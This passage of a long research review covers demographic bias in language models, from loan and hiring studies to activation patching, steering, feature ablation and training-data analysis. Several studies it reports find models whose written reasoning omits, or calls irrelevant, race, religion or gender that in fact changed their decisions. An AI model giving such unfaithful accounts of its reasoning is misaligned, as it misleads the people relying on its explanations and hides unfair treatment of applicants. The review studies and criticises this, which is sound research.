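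A single pair can't show that religion or ethnicity caused the change, because the models answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, and some decisions would have flipped even without an edit. The evidence of influence is the imbalance across hundreds or thousands of pairs. Individual pairs do show that Claude can write a plausible financial argument for either decision. A bank employee who read only the rejection might reasonably agree that a janitor's six-figure income needs checking, and would have no reason to suspect that Claude had accepted the same income from another applicant.

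### Which groups benefited

All 22 gender effects in the study favoured women, and all 21 race and ethnicity effects favoured the minority group. The search often tested the same attribute in several ways, so these 43 findings aren't independent. In hiring, for example, six of the factors were versions of gender. But the direction was the same across three tasks and models from several companies. Most of the hiring effects favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names, by about three to five points.

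The search excludes influences that models openly cite, and these could differ in direction from the effects it finds. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, avoided this problem by having 14 models answer only "yes" or "no", with no written reasoning. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or White Americans.

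GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. After correction for multiple tests, seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

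Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, possibly because of changes in post-training. The later pattern is well supported, but GPT-3.5 is the only pre-2024 model in the study, so the study can't show that older models in general favoured White men.

The direction also depends on the setting. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore, using cues such as languages and hobbies. The models favoured cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chinese people are the majority in Singapore, so the models don't favour minorities in general. Models may correct for a familiar signal such as a Black American name but not for a less obvious one. The difference in country and in the groups compared could also explain the result.

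The type of job could matter too. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description, for a software engineer, so their results don't show whether women would have the same advantage in nursing. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that a preference for women is common in such tests, but cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations followed the gendered language of advertisements in male-dominated fields.

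### Mentioning a factor and being influenced by it

Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases partly because its responses mention demographics more often than the other models' responses do. In university admissions, 67.5% of its ordinary responses discussed minority status, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok inferred one applicant's race from the name Shanice and wrote that her background "adds diversity value", although the prompt hadn't asked it to consider diversity. A reader of that response would at least know that race was a factor in the decision.

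In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant. This would be misleading if the background changed the decision anyway. The search counts such a dismissal as a citation, so it can exclude a factor that the model repeatedly calls irrelevant, even if that factor changes the decisions. The table may therefore omit some of the most misleading explanations.

In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) added information about gender, race or personal relationships to murder mysteries that had contained no such details. Every model they tested wrote that the information was irrelevant to its judgment, yet the information influenced its conclusions. A reader who trusted those statements would be worse off than one who saw no explanation.

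Race and gender had fairly small effects in this study, while relationships, especially hostile ones, had larger effects. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on identity and neglected other sources of bias. But a hostile relationship can suggest a motive for murder, so its effect is harder to call an error. The added details also affected the models' reasoning in cases where the final conclusion stayed correct, an influence that can be detected by comparing the explanations but not the conclusions.

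How often a model mentions an influence can also be a poor guide to how strongly it is affected. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this by adding misleading content, not demographic cues, to school mathematics questions. The added content changed a correct answer to a wrong one about equally often in GPT-4o (1.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.2%). But Claude's reasoning referred to it in 75% of trials, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

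### Biased reasoning and biased answers

A reader could also look for stereotypes in the reasoning, even where the model doesn't cite a person's group as the reason for its answer. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on five small models (about eight billion parameters or fewer). It used BBQ, the test in which the correct answer is often that there isn't enough information to choose between two people. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased.

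The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Biased reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but a reader who relied on it would miss some biased answers and suspect some fair ones.

The true connection may be stronger than the measured correlation. Rajwal and colleagues counted every incorrect answer as biased, including those that went against the stereotype or were unrelated to it. Such answers would lower the correlation even if biased reasoning always led to biased answers. Errors by the model that judged the reasoning could lower it further.

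The researchers also changed the reasoning directly. Giving a model unbiased reasoning that it had written itself generally made its answers fairer, and giving it biased reasoning made them worse. This shows that the text can influence the answer and isn't always a justification added afterwards, but not that the text contains everything that influenced the answer. In the loan example, Claude's negative description of the debt ratio may well have contributed to the rejection, while religion influenced which description it wrote.

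### Effects of longer reasoning

Many newer models can either answer immediately or write out reasoning first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared these two modes in five models. The test included ten moral dilemmas, each written in three versions that changed a detail such as the person's race, religion, age or criminal record. A dilemma counted as inconsistent if the model did not give the same verdict on all three versions.

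| Model | Inconsistent, instant mode | Inconsistent, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In thinking mode, inconsistency fell in three models and rose in none, and Madur concludes that thinking mode is a defensible default where fairness matters. The evidence is thin, because the improvement amounts to only four dilemmas across three models. The same study reworded ten other dilemmas without changing anyone's identity, and most of the models changed their verdict on one of them in thinking mode. The inconsistency remaining in the table is therefore no greater than ordinary rewording might produce.

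These figures also can't show which group a model disfavoured. Suppose that, out of ten dilemmas, a model judges immigrants more harshly than citizens in two and citizens more harshly in one. Three dilemmas are inconsistent, and immigrants are judged more harshly in one more dilemma than citizens are. If longer reasoning removes one case of each kind, only one dilemma is still inconsistent, but the difference between the groups is still one. The score would be the same if the groups were reversed. Finding the direction requires counting how often each version received the harsher verdict, as McNemar's test does with D⁺ and D⁻.

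Inconsistency can also fall in two ways. The model might become more lenient towards the group it had judged harshly, or harsher towards everyone else. Both changes make the verdicts equal, but only the first helps the people who were worse off.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a test that measures the direction of bias. Models matched words about topics such as career and family with names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means that every match fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean, and −1 means that every match goes against it. Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning lowered the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1. It made almost no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 to 0.49) or Llama 3.3 70B (0.46 with and without reasoning). For OpenAI, the comparison was between two different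 models, GPT-4.1 (0.41) and o3 (0.13).

Reasoning didn't produce a similar fall for words with positive or negative associations unrelated to social groups, which suggests that it doesn't weaken all automatic associations. The improvement was largest for a well-known racial stereotype about guilt and close to zero for skin tone and body weight. Reasoning may work by letting a model recognise a stereotype it has learned to avoid. That would help less with a loan application, where nothing in the task draws attention to a stereotype.

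*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning had a superficial effect on gender bias, and that improvements in one setting did not carry over to others. In the Singapore résumé study, asking for explanations may have increased the bias. In Rajwal and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning made some models fairer and others less fair.

Training a model to reason at length also doesn't necessarily make its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which has had such training, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base. Both models openly cited about 97% of the factors that significantly changed their loan decisions. Each model did not cite three such factors. One was race or ethnicity in both models, and the other two involved gender in QwQ and formal writing in the ordinary model.

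## What happens inside the model

A model's written reasoning can omit the factor that changed its decision, but that factor must still affect the calculations that produce the text. In an open model, researchers can inspect and alter these calculations to find which parts of the network respond to a demographic term and test whether changing those parts changes the answer.

### Layers, attention heads and patching

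A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers, and Gemma 2 9B has 42. Each layer adds information to the vectors. Researchers call the numbers at any point in this process activations.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. In "You are an Asian student", it can copy information about "Asian" into the vectors of later words. It consists of many attention heads, and each head calculates a weight for each earlier token that determines how much information to take from it. Saying that a head "attends to" a word means only that it gives the word a large weight. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model calculates a score called a logit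 for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the most probable.

Activation patching tests what one of these parts contributes. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student", and save the activations from the first run. They then run the second prompt again, replacing one part's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes to the one from the first run, that part carried information that made the difference. A demographic probe uses the same logic, but researchers swap a word in the prompt instead of a part's activations.

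### One word before "student"

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied this method to Llama 3.2 1B and, less fully, to two other models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The system prompt assigned one of 16 student personas, such as "You are an Asian student". Four used racial or national terms (Asian, Indian, African and British), four used colours (White, Black, Brown and Yellow), four used positive adjectives such as "good" and "intelligent", and four used negative ones such as "bad" and "dumb". The baseline persona was a helpful assistant.

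The models answered about 14,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the exam collection that Gupta and colleagues also used. Each prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the model had to choose a letter immediately. The experiment therefore measures changes in answers, not in step-by-step reasoning.

The probability of the correct answer was on average 0.27 percentage points lower with negative adjectives than with positive ones, a small but statistically significant difference. The racial and colour terms showed no consistent stereotyped pattern.

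The counts for Llama 3.2 1B show how little the identity mattered. This table gives the number of questions that the model answered correctly under only one of two identities:

| First identity | Second identity | Only first correct | Only second correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good student | Bad student | 272 | 245 |
| Good student | Sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| African student | British student | 197 | 195 |
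| White student | Black student | 188 | 157 |
| Helpful assistant | Asian student | 262 | 227 |
| Helpful assistant | White student | 300 | 246 |

Only the last row shows a significant difference by McNemar's test (5.3, against a threshold of 3.84), and it wouldn't remain significant after a correction for the ten pairs in the study. If the effect is real, it puts the White student at a disadvantage, contrary to the usual stereotype. The difference could also come from replacing "assistant" with "student".

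For the patching experiment, Poonia and Jain used only the questions that the model answered correctly under the first identity and incorrectly under the second. They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much this helped the correct answer, using the relative logit difference:

Δᵣ = [l(P) − l(C)] − [μ(P) − μ(C)]

Here C is the original run with the wrong answer, and P is the same run after patching. The logit of the correct answer is l, and the average logit of all four options is μ. The change in the average is subtracted because a component can help the correct answer by lowering the logits of the other options, which the change in l alone would miss. Suppose patching leaves the correct logit unchanged and lowers each of the three wrong ones by 0.4. The average falls by 0.3, so Δᵣ is 0 − (−0.3), or 0.3.

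In Llama 3.2 1B, the early MLP layers (1 to 3) and the middle attention layers (9 to 11) had the most consistent effects across all ten pairs. Patching the first MLP layer at the identity word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every word. The early layers had almost no direct effect on the output, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP layers turn the identity word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers use to influence the answer.

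The difference predictably starts at the identity word, since the prompts are otherwise nearly identical. The effect of patching the first MLP layer is more informative. It was large even though the patch left the word's original vector in place, so later layers apparently depend heavily on what the MLP adds to that vector.

The researchers also examined the 12 attention heads with the largest effects. Five consistently gave more weight to racial terms than to other identity terms, and another focused on colour terms. When they replaced the early MLP activations for a racial or colour term with those for a positive or negative adjective, the heads that had attended strongly to that term gave it much less weight. This is good evidence that the early layers supply the information these heads use.

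A head that attends strongly to "Asian" could be passing on a stereotype, or just the fact that the word refers to an ethnic group. The second explanation is at least as plausible here, because the racial terms didn't change the answers in a stereotyped way.

Poonia and Jain see more evidence of bias in the comparisons with the baseline. Patching in activations from the helpful assistant improved the answers of the Asian and White students, and they interpret this as removing a bias that had hampered the model's reasoning. But they tested the patch only on questions that the assistant had answered correctly and the student hadn't. For the Asian student, there were 262 such questions, and another 227 that only the student had answered correctly. The same patch would probably have made many of those 227 answers worse.

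### A direction for expertise

A demographic term could also change how a model represents someone's competence without visibly changing its answer. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They wrote one set of sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another typical of novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged the activations for each set at a middle layer and subtracted one average from the other:

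e = (average for expert sentences) − (average for novice sentences)

If we picture activations as points in space, e is an arrow from the novice average to the expert average. Researchers call such an arrow a direction. To score a prompt, Fuentes and Mueller took the activations h at its last token and measured how far they lay along the arrow, a calculation called projection:

E = (h · e) / ‖e‖

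The dot product h · e multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. Dividing by ‖e‖ keeps the length of e from affecting the score. A higher E means the activations look more like those for an expert. To check the score, the researchers gave the user either a relevant or an unrelated profession, and the relevant one produced a higher score in nearly every field.

A score could track expertise without influencing the model's answers. To test for an influence, the researchers added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model was running:

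h̃ = h + αe

This technique is called steering, and e is the steering vector. A positive α pushes the activations towards expertise, and a negative α pushes them away. Pushing towards expertise generally made the models' answers to work-related questions more complex, and pushing away made them simpler.

Steering also affected a hiring task, in which the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job. The researchers used 111 résumés, each with four names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. The table shows the share of applicants hired:

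| Model | Pushed towards expertise | No steering | Pushed away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction can clearly affect hiring, but these pushes were very large. In the work-related questions, α was 5 for the positive push and −5 or −10 for the negative one, which moved the activations by at least five times the average gap between experts and novices. A negative push that strong could lower hiring partly by disrupting the model. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of that drop came from disruption.

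It's also doubtful that the expertise score explains Llama 3 8B's ordinary hiring decisions, because the applicants it rejected often had higher scores than those it accepted. Steering the model towards adaptability or collaboration raised its hiring rate to 100%, so expertise wasn't the only direction with such an effect.

### Internal scores and visible answers

Fuentes and Mueller then added phrases such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. They compared the internal expertise score with the reading level of the answer, calculated from word length, sentence length and the share of uncommon words. Race and gender affected the expertise score more than the reading level, which barely changed. Income affected both, and low-income users received simpler answers.

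Some of the internal shifts contradicted common stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B had high expertise scores for low-income, Black and Hispanic users. When the researchers combined race and gender, Black and Hispanic women scored higher than other groups, and White men scored considerably lower. In Gemma 2 2B, White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users. The relatively low scores for Asian users suggest that the model was not simply copying familiar stereotypes about professional ability.

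Stating the user's occupation reduced the differences in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but often increased them in Gemma 2 9B. The reduction resembles the earlier finding that naming a profession almost eliminated ChatGPT-3.5's persona gaps.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of visible behaviour underestimate bias. This is plausible, but reading level captures only a small part of an answer, since two answers can be equally complex even if one gives worse advice. The internal score is also harder to interpret than the reading level, because a difference in activations matters to users only if it is large enough to affect the answers they receive.

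The hiring results are weaker support for this conclusion. The main text describes internal differences between groups that don't appear in the hiring rates, but the appendix reports no significant differences in either the internal scores or the hiring rates. For Gemma 2 9B, the average expertise scores of the four groups ranged only from 67.01 to 67.28. The hiring rates ranged from 76.6% to 80.2%, but 111 résumés per group are too few to reliably detect a gap of a few points.

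### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Steering can also test whether a model's representation of race affects its decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with hiring prompts that included instructions not to discriminate. These kept the gaps between groups close to zero in simple tests. But gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White applicants grew from 2 points to 11.

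All the significant gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The researchers had used Meta's careers page for the company description, and its language about diversity could have caused the gaps. When they removed that language, the gaps stayed about the same size in the three commercial models they checked. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, the decisions on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's name and pronouns, but neither race nor gender appeared as a factor in the written reasoning.

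To remove the influence in open models, Karvonen and Marks found one direction for race and one for gender, using a separate set of invented decision scenarios. As with expertise, each direction came from the difference between two groups' average activations, but they also adjusted for how much each number normally varies. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint between the two groups:

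v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint along it. Suppose texts about White applicants average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black applicants average 2. The midpoint is 3, so the edit sets every activation to 3 along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers applied both edits at every token and every layer. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

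The midpoint edit usually reduced the hiring gaps to less than one percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé signalled race through a university alumni group. Without the edit, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction without using any information about universities, so the edit's success here is strong evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the universities' prestige.

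The costs varied greatly between models. The table shows MMLU accuracy and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic hiring test, before and after the edit:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
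| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate after the edit. Even if race and gender each made a 12-point difference, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would increase the average by only about 12 points. An edit that brought the groups together near the middle should barely change the average. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient as well as more even-handed.

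An employer could adjust for that by raising the standard for acceptance. The loss of 3.7 points on MMLU is harder to repair. For Gemma 2 27B, though, both effects were very small, so removing the influence of race and gender doesn't necessarily make a model much less capable.

### Keeping knowledge of demographics

A model sometimes needs demographic knowledge, for example to recognise which names are common in a particular group. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could remove stereotypes from Gemma 2 9B while preserving this knowledge. The model assigned a race and a gender to each of 400 first names and 41 occupations. Names carry real information about race and gender, but the word "engineer" doesn't reveal an individual's race.

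The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as words for family members. They set selected features to zero and measured how evenly the model then distributed its labels:

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is group c's share of an occupation's labels, and R(c) is its share under an even distribution. A score of zero means every group received the same share, and a higher score means the labels were more concentrated.

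Removing the 100 features per layer that most influenced racial labels for names reduced racial bias for occupations by 34.2%, while accuracy on the names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. The model could therefore recognise most names without some of the features that contributed to occupational stereotypes. Racial labels became more balanced for engineers and sheriffs but less balanced for janitors and carpenters.

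The equivalent edit for gender reduced occupational bias by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy on names. The reduction in bias may come from only about three changed labels out of more than 300. Three occupations (cook, CEO and supervisor) account for almost all of it, and each appeared about eight times in the test. The sizes of the three changes match what a base-2 version of the score would give if one label had changed for each occupation.

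A separate test provides better evidence on gender. Shan and Mueller removed features linked to gender and occupation from a model and tested how often it identified the person a pronoun referred to. In sentences where the pronoun conflicted with the usual gender of an occupation, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy across all the sentences rose from 78.5% to 81.4%. This suggests that the edit made the model rely less on the stereotype without making it worse at understanding pronouns.

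The effect of removing features depended heavily on how they were chosen. For education, removing the features that most influenced the label increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to assign a bachelor's degree to too many occupations. Removing features that correlated with particular education levels reduced bias by 30.7%. For race, removing only the features that both methods selected nearly doubled the bias.

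Editing also affected the quality of the text. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to another language model. Removing the most influential features raised perplexity by about 30% on average. The increase was 3.4% for the successful race edit and 70.5% for removing features that linked gender to occupations.

The race edit that had worked also failed when the researchers asked for the label before the word. In that format, every race edit increased racial bias. If the stereotype were stored in one place, the effect of an edit should not depend so heavily on whether the word or the label comes first.

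Shan and Mueller found that the most influential features responded to dates, technical language and computer code, not to explicit words for race or gender. They suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. Alternatively, these features may have helped the model produce the list in the required format. That would explain why removing them affected the quality of the text and why the results depended on word order.

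### Correcting an inferred identity

Models can also form an impression of who the user is. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied this with 14,000 simulated conversations in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user either stated an identity or didn't, then asked for advice in six more messages. Those six messages mentioned either neutral topics or topics stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

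The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the model's activations. (These are different from demographic probes, which change the prompt.) When the user hadn't stated a race, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when the user asked directly about their race, none of the models named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of conversations.

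Stereotyped topics could outweigh the identity a user had stated. When a White user discussed topics associated with another race, the probe for Gemma chose that race more often than White. These topics also affected the results for gender in all three models, and the probe for Llama chose the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

This seems to conflict with the study of real conversations, where similar classifiers could predict very little about who the user was. The results probably differ because the simulated users mentioned one stereotyped interest after another, which is a much stronger signal than most people give when they ask about job hunting or travel. The simulated conversations show that a model can infer a user's group from stereotypes, but not how often this happens in normal use.

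To correct the wrong inferences, Neplenbroek and colleagues used the linear probe as a steering vector. They multiplied its weights for the stated group by a constant and added them to the activations in ten of the later layers. With this steering, the stated group was the most probable one at the end of more than 77% of conversations, and at the end of all of them for many groups. The models also mentioned that group more often. When the steering was too strong, the answer broke down until it contained only the group's name.

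Steering worked much less well for users who hadn't stated an identity. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "no information", the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to questions that touched on identity indirectly, such as a request for a story about a cultural festival. This limits the method's practical value, because people often ask for advice without describing themselves. Even where steering works, it replaces a guessed identity with a stated one, so identity can still affect the answer.

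### From location to origin

A linear probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a stereotype, but not that the model uses it. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared, in three models with eight or nine billion parameters, where probes detect stereotypes and where activations affect the output. Probes worked best in the middle layers, while estimated influence on the output was greatest at the final layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. Some of this gap is expected because the final layer directly determines the answer. Even so, the layer where a stereotype is easiest to detect may be a poor place to intervene.

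The researchers also removed individual features that responded more strongly to stereotyped answers than to others. Some removals reduced bias and others increased it. For disability, removing features tended to make Llama 3.1 8B's answers more stereotyped but made Gemma 2 9B's answers less so.

Even for a single model, the result depended on which sparse autoencoder the researchers used to divide its activations into features. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a feature reduced bias on average with one autoencoder, but the average effect was almost exactly zero with another. Tumurchuluun and colleagues therefore treat locating a feature as a starting point for further tests, not as evidence that removing it will reduce bias.

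In these studies, researchers patched, steered or edited only open and fairly small models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The leading commercial models may represent social groups differently, and outside researchers usually can't access their activations. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found hiring gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could test their edit only on open models.

Locating the preference for Black and female applicants inside a model also doesn't show where it came from. The preference could have come from patterns in the pretraining text, from post-training meant to prevent discrimination, or from both. Moving the activations to the midpoint could remove it in any of these cases. Patching activations between versions of the model from before and after post-training would help distinguish these explanations.

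## Evidence from training data and training stages

The usual explanation for persona effects is that models learn them from training text. Suppose web pages often mention religious people in connection with faith and rarely in connection with physics. A model trained to predict those pages will learn the pattern, and the words "a religious person" in a prompt may then lead it to answer as someone who knows little physics. Researchers have good evidence that training text pairs groups with traits and that models learn these pairings, but much less evidence that a persona makes the model use them in its reasoning.

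### Measuring associations in text

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the probabilities that a stretch of text contains the word u and the word v, and P(u, v) is the probability that it contains both. Suppose that, in a million sentences, "nurse" appears in 1,000 and "gentle" in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, about two sentences would contain both. If eight do, the words co-occur four times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A PMI of zero means the words co-occur as often as they would by chance.

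Two words can be strongly associated without reflecting a stereotype. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, used a similar measure on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The words most closely associated with "Arab" were mainly ones like "Palestinian" and "Syrian". Stereotypes became visible only when the researchers separated out the sentences that described a group negatively. In those, "Arab" was associated with "terrorist" and "bomb", and "white" with "supremacist" and "racists".

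White people had the highest share of negative descriptions of any racial group, at over 20%. One likely reason is that writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is relevant. The ranking of groups in web text therefore doesn't always match familiar stereotypes, so a persona effect that contradicts a stereotype could still come from the training text. A possible example is the low trust that models placed in white personas during discussions.

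### The first 7% of pretraining

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during training, to find out when models learn such associations. Most came from two model families: OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Both organisations publish their training text, which most developers don't.

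The researchers used two collections of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs). In one pair, Italy is known for being full of lazy people in one sentence and diligent people in the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than the other sentence, after adjusting for length.

In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 training steps (6.82% of pretraining), then stayed fairly stable. These CrowS-Pairs scores from an extra run with the same starting values show that much of the rise came even earlier. Step 20,000 is only about 1% of the way through pretraining.

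| Type of stereotype | Untrained model | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 46.1% | 57.7% |
| Gender | 56.9% | 63.4% |
| Race or colour | 53.0% | 57.1% |
| Disability | 50.8% | 73.8% |
| Socioeconomic status | 47.4% | 71.1% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 41.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 26.9% | 38.7% |

The 50% score that Yahia and colleagues treat as neutral is only roughly neutral. In the first column, the untrained model had learned nothing about religion, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the religious pairs. Its choices probably depend on how the sentences divide into tokens. The change from the untrained score is more informative than the distance from 50%. For religion the score doubled, so the model had learned to prefer stereotyped sentences more often, even though its score was still below 50%.

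To test whether the model had learned this from its text, the researchers estimated PMI from samples of each model's own training data. They counted how often the two words appeared within 40 words of each other and subtracted one association from the other:

ΔPMI = PMI(group, stereotyped word) − PMI(group, contrasting word)

If "Italy" scores 9 bits with "lazy" and 8 with "diligent", ΔPMI is 1. Even unrelated words score about 6 bits with a window this wide, but the subtraction removes that constant. The researchers correlated ΔPMI with the model's preference across all the pairs, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

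There was no positive correlation at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onwards there was a significant one in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both collections. It held for most types of bias, so a single type can't account for it.

This is good evidence that the models' preferences reflect their training text, because it compares individual sentence pairs instead of relying on a general resemblance. But it's still a correlation, and some stereotyped sentences may be more natural English, which would make their words co-occur more often and also make the model prefer them. Yahia and colleagues also show that bias and general language ability grew together, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 across checkpoints, but this adds little because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate.

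### Different seeds and data recipes

The researchers next compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which affects a model's starting values and training. Overall scores were similar, with standard deviations of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores for individual types of bias varied more. Those for physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs.

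They also compared 25 models with one billion parameters each, trained on different data recipes. Some recipes left out a source, some filtered the text for quality, and some mixed two collections in different proportions. The effects were inconsistent. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by estimated quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

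Changing the proportions of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in the training data had no consistent effect on the StereoSet score either. The score was 61.0% with no DCLM-Baseline, 61.8% with 25%, 61.4% with 50%, 63.5% with 75% and 61.9% with only DCLM-Baseline. Each mix was tested with only one seed, and changing the seed alone can move the score by about a point, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

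This is weaker evidence against training text as the cause of the bias than it first appears, because none of the recipes targeted the pairing of groups with traits. If ordinary web text contains much the same pairings wherever it comes from, swapping one large collection for another should make little difference.

### Patching between base and post-trained models

Yahia and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on stereotypes about gender, race and profession. Post-training changed the overall bias scores little. The researchers then used patching between versions to examine whether post-training had changed how the models produce biased preferences. This kind of patching could help trace a bias to a training stage.

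They measured a model's preference as the average difference in log probability between the stereotyped sentence and its counterpart. Each test had three runs. The clean run used the ordinary sentence. The corrupted run added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", so that the model could no longer use it properly. The patched run kept the noise but restored the clean activations at one token and layer. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that this recovers:

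NIE = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.08 after patching, the NIE is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75.

To compare the versions, the researchers copied clean activations from the base model into the corrupted run of the post-trained model, and vice versa. In both directions, the patches recovered about as much of the preference as a model's own activations did. The preferences changed only modestly in size. For professions, they rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

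Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the representation of bias from pretraining, but a narrower conclusion is safer. The noise had removed information about which group the sentence described, so a patch could restore the preference just by supplying the word "Italy" again. The result shows that the two versions of the model represent the sentence in compatible ways, but it doesn't establish that the patched activations contain the stereotype itself.

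The test also used isolated sentences, whereas post-training mainly teaches a model how to reply to people. Post-training could change how a model treats job applicants without much changing its preference between two sentences about Italians.

### More women, but the same men's jobs

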